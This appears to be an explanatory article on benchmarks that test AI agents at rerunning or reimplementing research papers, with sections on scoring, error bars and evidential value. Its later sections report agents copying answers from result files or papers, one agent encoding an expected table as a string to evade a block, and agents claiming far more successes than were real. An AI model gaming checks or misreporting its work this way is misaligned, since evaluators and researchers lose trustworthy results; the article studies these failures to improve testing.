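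The agent also has to decide how much time and computing power to use on each experiment. This is rarely difficult in CORE-Bench because the authors' code takes at most 45 minutes to run. *RECLAIM* gives the agent a budget of hours on H100s, which are powerful graphics processors, to use as it chooses. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. On the papers with the largest budget, 96 hours, agents used 6.2% of it and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Running out of computing power therefore didn't cause most of the failures. Some agents never started an experiment, which happened ten times on papers without code but only once when the code, data and weights were all available.

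Starace and colleagues saw poor planning in PaperBench too, where none of the agents worked out a good strategy for the limited time. Being able to write each part of a program is of little use if the agent doesn't leave time to combine the parts and run them.

### Where agents lose points on PaperBench

PaperBench reports separate scores for its three types of requirement, which show how much of an agent's work was only code. The scores are averages over the 20 papers, except the human score, which covers three.

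| Agent or people | Writing code | Running it | Matching results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The models earned nearly all of their points for writing code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score in the main test, 21.0%, but hardly any of its experiments ran as required and almost none of its results matched the paper. Starace and colleagues conclude that the models were good at writing a lot of code but not at combining, testing and running it.

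Some of the drop from one column to the next is unavoidable, because a program with an important part missing won't run as required, and a program that doesn't run can't produce the right result. An agent that submits no reproduce.sh gets zero for both running and matching. The human participants also lost most of their points after the coding stage, even with 48 hours of work. But their score for running code was more than a quarter of their score for writing it, compared with about a tenth for o1 with IterativeAgent and a twentieth for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

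When Starace and colleagues extended o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36, its score for written code stayed about the same, while its score for running the code rose from 4.5% to 7.4%. That increase is small enough to be partly chance. The 12-hour limit was not the main reason o1 scored low on running the code.

PaperBench Code-Dev, the code-only version of the test, removes the two columns where agents did worst. This reduces the cost of grading from about $66 to $10 per paper, and the agent doesn't need a graphics processor. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one. Its score for written code on the full test was 43.3%, so the higher Code-Dev score doesn't mean that o1 wrote better code when it had no experiments to run.

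Starace and colleagues describe Code-Dev as a rough early indication of how an agent would do on the full test. For o1, the correlation between the two scores was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also fitted a straight line to the scores:

full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 5 percentage points

This line gives a full score of about 24.5% for a code-only score of 43.4%, and would give about 47% for Qwen3.8-Max's 93%. The 47% is unreliable as a prediction, because the line describes one model from 2024 and newer models may be much better at running their programs. If they aren't, the code-only and full scores could be that far apart.

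Newer results on the full test don't include separate scores for the three types. Chen and colleagues gave agents 24 hours per paper and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold averaged 29.5%, and AiScientist with the GLM-5 model averaged 33.7%. These scores are surprisingly low next to the 90.5% that Qwen reported for GPT-5.6 Sol on the code-only version.

Poor performance in running experiments can't explain the whole gap. The 2025 scores imply that the requirements for written code make up roughly half of the total weight. If GPT-5.5 had met 90% of them, it would have scored about 45% even if none of its experiments had run, so its code must have scored much lower than 90%. The gap may be partly due to GPT-5.6 Sol being a newer model and Qwen using a different scaffold and judge. An agent may also write less code when it has to spend part of its time running experiments.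 Without the separate scores, we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

*RECLAIM* has more recent data on the last step, matching the result, though with other models and papers. When the authors had released code and data but no trained weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result on 22 of 33 papers but fully reproduced only nine. Across all four agents, in 37 of the 132 attempts of this kind, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the accepted range. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand on the same machines, so some agents may have done everything right and still got a different number because of the hardware or the random seed.

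### Is rerunning just the easier part of reimplementation?

Reimplementing a paper and rerunning its code require some of the same skills. An agent that can't install a library, start a long experiment or read a log will do badly at both. A complete reimplementation also ends with the agent running a repository, so it seems that an agent able to reimplement papers should have no trouble rerunning their code.

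But an agent can avoid some of the hardest parts of rerunning by writing its own code. In the CORE-Bench task on simulating spread through a network, the agent failed because it couldn't identify the right old version of a library. An agent with only the paper could have used the new version or written the simulation without that library. It also wouldn't have to trace a figure through the authors' scripts or decide which of several saved models they used.

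The authors' files also make new kinds of failure possible. In nine attempts in *RECLAIM*, the agent took its number from the released files instead of running the experiment. This never happened with papers without code. Using a repository well also takes judgement. Agents ran the authors' main program in 58 of the 73 successful attempts but in only 160 of the 299 failed ones. When they had to change the code, the successful agents reported the change and showed that it didn't affect how the result was calculated. An agent that can write good programs from scratch may not be this careful when changing existing code.

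People often have trouble with rerunning too, so having the code doesn't guarantee an easy reproduction. Siegel and colleagues looked at 28 attempts from the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers try to reproduce published papers. All the code and data were available, but participants reproduced ten of the papers only partly. Their success rate of 64% was almost the same as the 63.5% Raff achieved without the authors' code. The papers and the standards for success were different, though, so the similar rates don't mean that the two tasks are equally hard.

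For most papers, an agent is probably still better off with the code. Agents in RECLAIM succeeded about twice as often when they had it, and those in CORE-Bench did better when they repaired the authors' program than when they wrote a new one. The exceptions are likely to be papers with simple, well-described methods whose code depends on software that no longer installs. A good programmer might rebuild such a method in an afternoon but take longer to get the original code running.

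## Why can scores on the two kinds of task not be compared?

An agent that scores 80% on a rerunning test and 40% on a reimplementation test is not necessarily twice as good at rerunning code as at reimplementing papers. The 80% may be the share of tasks on which it got every answer right, while the 40% is a weighted share of hundreds of small requirements. The tests also differ in their papers, time limits and graders, and some of these differences alone can double a score.

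### One attempt, two scores

Imagine a reimplementation task whose rubric gives 40% of the weight to writing the code, 25% to running it and 35% to matching the results. An agent writes all the code, runs half of the experiments and matches none of the results. Its rubric score is

0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.525

or 52.5%. With an all-or-nothing score, the same attempt gets zero, because the agent has no correct result to report.

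Partial credit can also change the score on a rerunning task. Suppose an agent runs the authors' code and has to report four values. It gets three right but copies the fourth from the wrong row of a table. CORE-Bench would give it zero, while a rubric that weighted the four values equally would give it 75%.

No formula can convert one kind of score into the other, because the two scoring rules can rank the same agents differently. Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks with four values each. Agent A gets every value right on five tasks and every value wrong on the other five, so it scores 50% with or without partial credit. Agent B gets three of the four values right on every task, so it scores 75% with partial credit and 0% without it.

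Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, collected results from 30 benchmarks to study differences like these. They write the all-or-nothing rule as a product:

S = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is 1 if the agent passes a check and 0 if it fails, so one failure makes S zero no matter how many other checks the agent passes. A reader therefore can't tell from S alone how close the agent came. When Krsteski and colleagues rescored stored results under different rules, measured performance changed. An all-or-nothing score could be close to zero even though the agents had passed many of the checks.

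The number of checks per paper also affects scores. CORE-Bench has about two questions per paper, while PaperBench has an average of 416 requirements. An agent with a 99% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would meet all 416 only 1.5% of the time. The real figure would be higher because requirements from one paper tend to be met or missed together, but almost every agent would probably still score zero on an all-or-nothing version of PaperBench.

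### Other differences between the tests

CORE-Bench and PaperBench differ in much more than their scoring rules.

| | CORE-Bench, hard level | PaperBench, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 45 from computer science, social science and medicine, with code that runs | 20 from one machine-learning conference, with authors willing to help |
| Reference result | three runs of the authors' code | the paper, as described in the rubric |
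| Tolerance | a range calculated from the three runs | the wording of each requirement |
| Limits | experiments that take less than 45 minutes | 12 hours with one graphics processor |
| Scaffold in the original tests | AutoGPT or CORE-Agent | BasicAgent or IterativeAgent |
| Grader | a program that compares answers | a language model |
| Highest achievable score | below 100% before the testers corrected errors | unknown |

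The choice of papers alone can double an agent's average score. In the results that Starace and colleagues published for each paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 27% on the ten papers where it did best and 13% on the other ten, with the same agent, rubric method and judge. Sorting the papers by score exaggerates the effect, but a different selection could easily have produced a noticeably different average. Both groups also selected papers for practical reasons. For example, Siegel and colleagues left out repositories of 10 GB or more, and Starace and colleagues excluded papers if at least 75% of the authors had affiliations that made them unlikely to collaborate.

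The source of the reference result can decide whether an agent passes. Suppose the paper on diseased leaves reports an accuracy of 87.4%, but the published code gives 85% because the authors changed it after writing the paper. An agent that reruns the code and reports 85% passes a test like CORE-Bench. Another agent that rebuilds the classifier correctly and also gets 85% may fail a test that takes its reference result from the paper.

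Counting only the best of several attempts can also double a score. For example, an agent that succeeds in 40% of independent attempts would score 78% on the best of three. In AutoExperiment, scores are likewise higher with five attempts (Pass@5) than with one (Pass@1).

Scaffolds can cause large differences in scores within a single test, as they did for GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench. A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds but solve different tasks with each. Nadgir and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1 with each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but on 12 of the 39 tasks it succeeded with only one of them.

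Scores don't always run from 0% for an incapable agent to 100% for a perfect one, either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adjusts for this before it combines results from different benchmarks. As Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains, the group sets the score expected from random guessing to 0 and, if it knows a benchmark's error rate, sets the highest possible score to 1. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers, so even a perfect solver would have scored only about 57% there. The adjustment is

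adjusted score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose an agent that can't run anything can still score 20% on the rerunning test by using shortcuts, and errors in the reimplementation test limit every agent to 80%. Adjusting for these limits changes the original rerunning score from 80% to (80 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 75%, and the reimplementation score from 40% to 40 / 80 = 50%. The same agent now seems one and a half times as good at rerunning as at reimplementing, rather than twice as good. PaperBench scores can't be adjusted this way yet, because nobody has established the highest achievable score.

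Grading errors are harder to correct. CORE-Bench's program treats identical answers alike, so a wrong reference result affects every agent that finds the right answer. PaperBench's language-model judge may mark the same submission differently on a second grading. It agreed with human graders on about 83% of the requirements, but we can't correct every score by assuming a 17% error rate. If the judge made that many mistakes in both directions, an agent that met no requirements would score about 17%, yet several agents scored less than 7%. The judge probably detects missing code more reliably than subtly wrong code, so its error rate depends on what the agent submits.

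### How precise is each score?

A score also depends on which papers happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar tasks. The standard error then measures how far the score on the sample typically is from the score on the whole collection. For n independent tasks that the agent either passes or fails, with a share p of passes, it is

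√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent solves 78% of 45 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 45) = 0.062, or about 6 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 66% to 90%.

This method relies on the averages of large samples approximately following a bell curve (the central limit theorem). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it makes the intervals too narrow for small benchmarks. They simulated many tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely if an agent gets everything right, because the standard error is then zero.

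Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples. For an agent that solves 35 of 45 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from about 64% to 87%. For an agent that solves all 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1, it runs from 91% to 100%.

PaperBench has only 20 papers, but Starace and colleagues say this number can be misleading because the rubrics test agents on thousands of requirements. If all 8,316 requirements were independent and equally weighted, the standard error of a 21% score would be less than half a percentage point.

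The requirements for a paper aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands the paper's method or forgets to submit reproduce.sh can fail dozens of them for the same reason. More requirements per paper show in more detail what the agent did with that paper, but they can't show how it would do with a different one.

For tests like this, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how strongly the scores on a paper's requirements are related. If they are unrelated, each requirement counts as a separate observation, but if an agent always passes or fails all of a paper's requirements together, the whole paper counts as one. In DROP, a reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

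Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published averages on individual PaperBench papers range from 5% to 41%, and their spread implies a standard error of roughly 2.0 points for the overall score. About 420 independent requirements would give the same precision as PaperBench's 8,316. Starace and colleagues report a smaller error of 0.8 points, but they measured how much the average changed when the agent attempted the same 20 papers again. Their figure doesn't include the variation that comes from which papers were chosen.

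The same lead in points can therefore be stronger evidence on one benchmark than on the other. A six-point lead on CORE-Bench is about one standard error of a single agent's score, so it could easily be luck. On PaperBench, six points would be about three standard errors, which is much harder to dismiss as luck. The standard error is smaller on PaperBench because papers receive partial credit, so an agent's scores vary less from paper to paper than they would if each were zero or one.

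Repeating the tasks removes only some of the uncertainty. Miller divides the variance (the square of the standard error) into a part due to the choice of tasks and a part due to luck in each attempt:

variance of the score = (V + L / K) / n

V is the variation in difficulty between tasks, L is the average variation between attempts at the same task, and K is the number of attempts per task. In Miller's example, where some tasks are almost always solvable and others almost never, four attempts per task halve the variance compared with one attempt. Even unlimited attempts would reduce it by only two-thirds, because more attempts don't reduce the variation between tasks.

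In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much luck affects individual attempts, using 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. A score from a single run could change by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that testers need about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

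All these calculations treat the papers as a random sample. Neither CORE-Bench nor PaperBench chose its papers at random, so the standard errors don't account for any selection bias.

### Can statistics put the tests on one scale?

We can still compare how agents rank on the two tests, even if a score of 60% means something different on each. If ten agents take both tests and finish in nearly the same order, we can conclude that agents that are better at rerunning code also tend to be better at reimplementing papers.

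There is good evidence that such rankings often agree. Krsteski and colleagues ranked models by the capability they estimated from their collection, then compared that ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale for many benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. But a ranking only compares agents with one another, so an agent can come first on both tests and still be much better at one kind of work than the other.

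The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further by placing both models and benchmarks on a numerical scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly the score rises with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

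Two benchmarks can be linked through models that have taken both. Suppose tests A and B each have a slope of 1, and model X scores 50% on A and 27% on B. According to the formula, B is one unit harder than A. Model Y takes only A and scores 73%, which places it one unit above X. Model Z takes only B and scores 50%, which also places it one unit above X. Y and Z are therefore equally capable, even though their scores differ.

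With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because these provide little overlap. The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty does not change its result. Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

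*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which measures how the price of AI services changes after accounting for quality, uses another method. It first estimates a scale from a smaller set of well-covered benchmarks. It then adds the other benchmarks without letting them change the scale, so a new benchmark with only a few scores can't distort it.

Neither method makes raw percentages equivalent. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). A model with a capability of 140 should score higher on WeirdML (39%) than on ARC-AGI (25%), but a model with a capability of 150 should score higher on ARC-AGI (72%) than on WeirdML (59%).

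The same formula shows why "twice as good" doesn't follow from 80% and 40%. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1. If the agent scores 80% on the rerunning test and 40% on the reimplementation test, the formula gives it a single capability and makes the reimplementation test about 18 points more difficult. Other agents would then have these expected scores:

| Capability compared with the first agent | Rerunning test | Reimplementation test | Ratio |
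|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points lower | 35% | 8% | 4.2 |
| the same | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |
| 10 points higher | 92% | 64% | 1.4 |
| 20 points higher | 97% | 83% | 1.2 |

The ratio falls because the stronger agents have little room left to improve on the rerunning test. The tests are the same in every row, and no agent is unusually suited to either one.

The main weakness of this approach is that it assumes one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say outright that this isn't true, but the simplification works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. Claude models were among the exceptions, doing better than predicted on SWE-Bench-Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images.

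We compare rerunning with reimplementation to measure how an agent's skill at one differs from its skill at the other. A single capability number averages the two skills. If an agent is unusually good at repairing other people's code but bad at designing its own, the difference appears only as an error in the predicted scores, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of bad luck or an unsuitable scaffold.

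Another practical limitation of Epoch AI's index is that its 59 benchmarks include neither CORE-Bench nor PaperBench. Adding them would require scores from many models on both. In the original tests, only GPT-4o was run on both, with a different scaffold on each, and a badly chosen scaffold would make a test look harder than it is. With scores from enough models using the same scaffold on both tests, linking could show which test is harder and by how much, but it still couldn't turn 80% and 40% into measurements of two separate skills.

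### Designing a fair comparison

To measure how much the authors' code helps, testers should give the same agent the same papers with and without the code, and change nothing else. Existing experiments come close, but they use different papers, remove only one function from the code, or have the testers, not the agent, run the authors' code.

The testers would first need papers with public data and working code. They would run the code several times on the machines the agent will use. The papers should also be newer than the model's training data, because an agent that remembers the code would have it even when reimplementing the paper from scratch. *ReproBAIT* can't rule out this kind of leakage, because its researchers have no access to the models' training data.

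In both conditions, the agent would get the paper, the data and the same questions, such as the new classifier's accuracy on the test photographs. In one, it would also get the repository. The testers would block the repository's website in both conditions and start each attempt in a fresh session, so that the agent couldn't use what it learned in the other attempt.

The scaffold, hardware and time limit would also be the same. A short time limit could make reimplementation look impossible when the agent only needed longer to write the code. The testers could therefore save the agent's answers at regular intervals, much as Starace and colleagues saved o1's work, and compare the two conditions after each interval.

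For the scores to be comparable, success would have to depend only on the results. If the testers gave points for correct code, an agent with the repository would get many of them before doing any work. The accepted range of results would also have to allow for reasonable differences between implementations. Repeated runs of the authors' code show how much the result varies with the random seed, but not how much it varies when a competent programmer makes a different choice about something the paper leaves out. If rebuilt leaf classifiers can reasonably reach anything from 85% to 89%, the testers should accept that whole range in both conditions.

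Suppose an agent attempts 40 papers under these rules, with the following results:

| | Succeeds without the code | Fails without the code |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the code | 15 papers | 17 papers |
| Fails with the code | 1 paper | 7 papers |

The agent succeeds on 32 papers with the code (80%) and 16 without it (40%). Miller recommends calculating the difference for each paper first and then the standard error of those differences. This gives a difference of 40 points with a standard error of 8.6. If the testers treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of papers, the standard error would be 10. Comparing each paper with itself lowers the standard error because some papers are easy in both conditions and others are hard in both, and this variation cancels out.

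The 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about 23 to 57 points. Testing more papers, or making several attempts at each, would narrow it. But the original percentages would now mean that the agent reproduced twice as many of these papers with the code as without it. The paper it reproduced only without the code should be checked, in case a broken installation caused the failure with the code.

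## What does success or failure on each kind of task show?

A successful rerun shows that the authors' code produces the reported numbers, but if the code has a bug, the rerun repeats it. A successful reimplementation is better evidence for the paper, because a new program written from the text produced the same result. Either success is also evidence of the agent's ability, provided the agent didn't copy the reported numbers or, when reimplementing, the authors' code.

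### How much should a result change our minds about the paper?

Suppose we start with a probability of 0.7 that the plant-disease paper's result is sound, meaning that a network trained and tested as the paper describes would label about 87.4% of new photographs correctly. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

If the result is sound, a rerun succeeds with probability 0.9, since an installation sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the finding. If it isn't sound, the rerun still succeeds with probability 0.85. For example, if the authors' scripts let some test photographs slip into the training set, they will do so again and print 87.4%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the result is sound after a successful rerun is

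(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85) = 0.63 / 0.885 ≈ 0.71

The numerator is the probability that the result is sound and the rerun succeeds. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the result is unsound and the rerun succeeds. The successful rerun raises our confidence that the result is sound by about one percentage point.

A reimplementation succeeds less often, say with probability 0.5 if the result is sound, because the agent may make a mistake or the paper may omit a setting. If the result is unsound, it succeeds with probability 0.1, since the new program would have to contain the same mistake or match the reported number by luck. Success raises the probability that the result is sound from 0.7 to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.03), or about 0.92, while failure lowers it to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.27), or about 0.56.

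The table adds a weaker and a stronger agent.

| Test | Succeeds if sound | Succeeds if unsound | Probability of soundness after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Reimplementation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Reimplementation, weak agent | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Reimplementation, strong agent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The weak agent's success is as convincing as the middling one's, because both are five times as likely to succeed on a sound result as on an unsound one. The weak agent's failure is very little evidence against a result, because it usually fails even when the result is sound. The best of the four agents in *RECLAIM* reproduced 15% of the papers without code, so its failures are no reason to distrust a paper. If agents become much more reliable, a failed reimplementation will be a serious warning.

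In this example, a failed rerun lowers the probability by nine points, much more than a successful one raises it. But the 0.9 is appropriate for repositories that somebody has already checked. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites work by Arvan, Pina and Parde, who tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers from open code and data and succeeded with only 25%. When failures are that common, one failed rerun is weak evidence against a finding.

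### Right numbers, wrong explanation

Some papers report real numbers but explain them wrongly or incompletely. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examines a well-known case from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

They compared two methods, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and its successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Both try to stop the program from changing its behaviour too much in one update. PPO does this by "clipping", which uses the ratio

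r = new probability of an action / old probability of the action

The usual limit on the change is 20%. If an action worked well and its old probability was 0.10, there is no benefit in that update to raising the probability above 0.12. Many researchers believed clipping was why PPO did better than TRPO.

The standard PPO code, published by OpenAI, also contains nine changes to the training that the PPO paper leaves out or barely describes. For instance, it rescales the rewards, cuts off extreme observations, and chooses the network's starting values in a particular way. Sometimes it also makes its adjustments smaller as training goes on. None of these changes depends on clipping, so a programmer can add most of them to TRPO.

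Engstrom and colleagues tested both methods with and without these details on three simulated movement tasks. They averaged each score over at least 80 trained programs.

| Method | Extra details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Walker2d, standard PPO beat plain TRPO by 501 points, but PPO without its extra implementation details trailed plain TRPO by 56. On Humanoid, TRPO with those details beat standard PPO by 224 points. So the details account for much of the advantage people had attributed to PPO itself.

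Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clipping and kept whichever details worked best. This version scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831, and they concluded that clipping isn't necessary for high performance. That seems right for Humanoid, but this version was clearly worse than standard PPO on Walker2d, so clipping may still help on some tasks.

An agent that reran the standard code would get PPO's high scores, but the rerun wouldn't show that clipping wasn't their main cause. An agent that wrote PPO from the paper alone might produce something close to the version without the details, which scored 15% to 17% lower on these tasks. A tester who allowed a 5% margin would record a failure. That failure would be useful because it would show that the paper had left out something important, but the tester would still need the authors' code to find out what. This case fits both Drummond's argument that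 an exact repetition adds little support for an idea and the reply that researchers need the code to explain a disagreement.

### How often do papers and code disagree?

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches between 72 papers and their code, taken from complaints users posted on GitHub and reports by people who tried to reproduce the papers. It includes only differences that change the method, and leaves out bugs and settings that a user can easily correct. Some of the repositories belonged to people who had reimplemented a paper rather than to its authors.

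In 55% of the 92 mismatches between paper and code, the code did something different from what the paper described. For example, one paper describes a network that multiplies a layer's output by one learned value and adds another, but the code first squeezes both values into the range from 0 to 1, so the network can't double a signal or subtract from it. In the other mismatches, either the paper omitted an important step in the code or the code lacked a step in the paper. About a quarter of all the mismatches concerned the loss function.

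Baumgärtner and Gurevych looked for papers that had mismatches, so these numbers don't show how common mismatches are. They also examined 20 of their collected papers more closely, with the help of three language models, and found 129 mismatches, an average of more than six per paper. An average paper may have fewer, but complaints on GitHub evidently reveal only some of the mismatches.

An agent that reruns the code can easily miss such a mismatch between the paper and the code, because the program runs and prints the expected number. Reimplementing the method from the text tests whether the mismatch affects the result. If a new network without the squeezing step gets the same accuracy, the paper's description was wrong, but the error did not affect the result.

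Having a language model read the paper and the code and list the differences would take less work. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tried this with 22 models, and the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real mismatches. Models had the most trouble with steps that the paper omits. Programs contain many details that a paper doesn't need to mention, so the model has to judge which ones matter. PPO's extra details are of this kind. Newer models may find more, but when a model that misses about half the mismatches reports none, that is only weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

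Reruns are better at finding mistakes in the published numbers. In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, Baek and Pradel (2026) built an agent called Artisan, which writes a script to regenerate a paper's table from that paper's code and data. They tested it on 60 tables from 23 software-engineering papers. Reviewers at major conferences had already examined the code for all 23 papers and given it a badge for reusability, but 20 tables from 13 of the papers didn't match the code's output.

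| Cause | Tables |
|---|---|
| The public code or data differed from the version used for the paper | 9 |
| Somebody copied a number into the paper incorrectly | 5 |
| Somebody rounded a number incorrectly | 4 |
| The code or data contained an error | 2 |

Six of the 20 tables came from earlier papers that Pradel co-wrote. Excluding rounding errors, Baek and Pradel reported 16 mismatches to the papers' authors, who confirmed 14. One table gave a value of 1.15 instead of 0.15. A careful rerun finds this kind of mistake at once, while a reimplementation might only produce a puzzling difference. But a wrong digit may not affect the paper's conclusion, so a failed rerun doesn't necessarily mean that the finding is false.

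A successful rerun can also hide a problem if the agent repairs the code. One of the papers reports p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, adjusted for the number of tests. The published script saved the unadjusted values, so Artisan's first attempt failed. When its checking program reported that the p-values were wrong, Artisan added the adjustment and reproduced the table. A tester who recorded only the success would not learn that the published script doesn't produce the published table.

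### Is the paper or the agent at fault?

When a reimplementation fails, testers can narrow down the cause if they know that the original code works. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) used 48 social-science papers whose results other researchers had fully reproduced with the original code. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper. Agents got this description and the original data, and had to write new code for each table of results.

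The best agent, GPT-5.4 with the OpenCode scaffold, got the right sign for 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for guessing "positive" every time. A coefficient measures how strongly one quantity is associated with another. More than 80% of the agent's coefficients were also within the paper's own margin of uncertainty, 1.96 standard errors either side of the published value. These papers evidently contain enough information for an agent to recover most of the results, at least roughly.

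Where the results differed, another agent compared the new code with the original to find the cause. It most often blamed the paper for describing the code incompletely or incorrectly, and next most often blamed the reimplementing agent. People who checked a sample of 49 explanations agreed with only 33 and were unsure about 10, so the exact share it assigned to each cause is unreliable, but the examples are convincing. One paper doesn't specify which number in the data stands for the Democratic Party. Claude Code assumed 100, and GPT-5.4 with OpenCode assumed 200, which was correct.

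GPT-5.4 did better on that table by guessing what the text left unclear. Another agent read the same description and made a different, equally reasonable guess. A single successful reimplementation is therefore weaker evidence that a paper is complete than it seems. Stronger evidence would be several agents, using different models, reaching the same result without having to guess.

Repeated attempts by the same agent are also useful, because one attempt can give a fair impression of a whole paper and still get a particular number wrong. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times on 20 of the papers. The overall grades for the tables rarely changed much, but the same coefficient differed between two runs by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25% to 32% of cases.

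### Copied answers

An agent can get the right number without running a program, by copying it from the paper or from output that the authors left in the repository. Success then provides almost no evidence about either the paper or the agent.

Baek and Pradel measured how often agents copied the numbers instead of computing them, using 60 tables. The best general-purpose agent they tried, mini-swe-agent with GPT-5.1, submitted scripts that printed the right table in 26 tasks, but 12 of those scripts had copied the numbers. A grader that compared only the tables would have given the agent 43%, but its score excluding the copied tables was 23%.

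Artisan hides the digits of the target table from the agent and uses a second language model to reject scripts that copy. With this check, only 2 of its 60 final scripts were copies, and 44 were valid reproductions. Without it, 21 were copies and 27 were valid. Baek and Pradel then looked at how 30 scripts had copied their results:

| Source of the copied numbers | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Result files saved with the code | 12 |
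| The text of the paper's PDF | 7 |
| Output saved in notebooks | 7 |
| Remarks elsewhere in the paper | 3 |
| A copy of the paper downloaded from the web | 1 |

During Artisan's development, an agent that wasn't supposed to include the expected table in its script encoded the table as a string of letters and digits, which the script then decoded. Blocking one way of copying the answer evidently isn't enough, because there are many others. The checking model also accepted 3 of the 30 copies as real work.

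It can be hard to say where copying begins. Half of Baek and Pradel's reference scripts start from raw measurements that the papers' authors saved, and repeat only the final analysis. Baek and Pradel count this as valid because some of the full experiments would take hundreds of hours. Such a script tests the analysis but reuses the authors' measurements, including any that are wrong.

CORE-Bench's original tasks also had shortcuts, which Nadgir and colleagues say were hard to notice at first because earlier agents hadn't got far enough to use them. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* retested agents on the benchmark's social-science tasks after removing everything that identified the papers, to stop agents from looking up the published results. It concludes that the original version overstated agents' ability. Agents still did well without the identifying details, with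 failure rates of 1.2% for Claude Code and 16.7% for Codex, so looking up answers can't explain most of their success.

Results can also leak from one attempt to the next. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that, in one test, Claude Code used a folder of results left by an earlier run and so skipped a computation that other agents had to do from scratch. In another test, it reported two accuracies as the results of one method. Both came from real experiments, but on two versions of the model that could not be used together.

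An agent's own report does not reliably show whether it succeeded. In *RECLAIM*, a separate language model traces each reported number back to the run that produced it and scores copied numbers as zero. Over 400 attempts, the agents claimed 128 successes and that model confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, of which at most 10 were real. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 successes when 27 were confirmed.

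Agents can also copy the published results in reimplementation tasks if they can see them. Kohler and colleagues gave agents the results in early versions of their test, and the agents often copied them. The researchers now withhold the paper and provide its tables with every number blanked out. A program searches the logs for forbidden files and websites, and a separate check looks for results typed directly into the agent's code.

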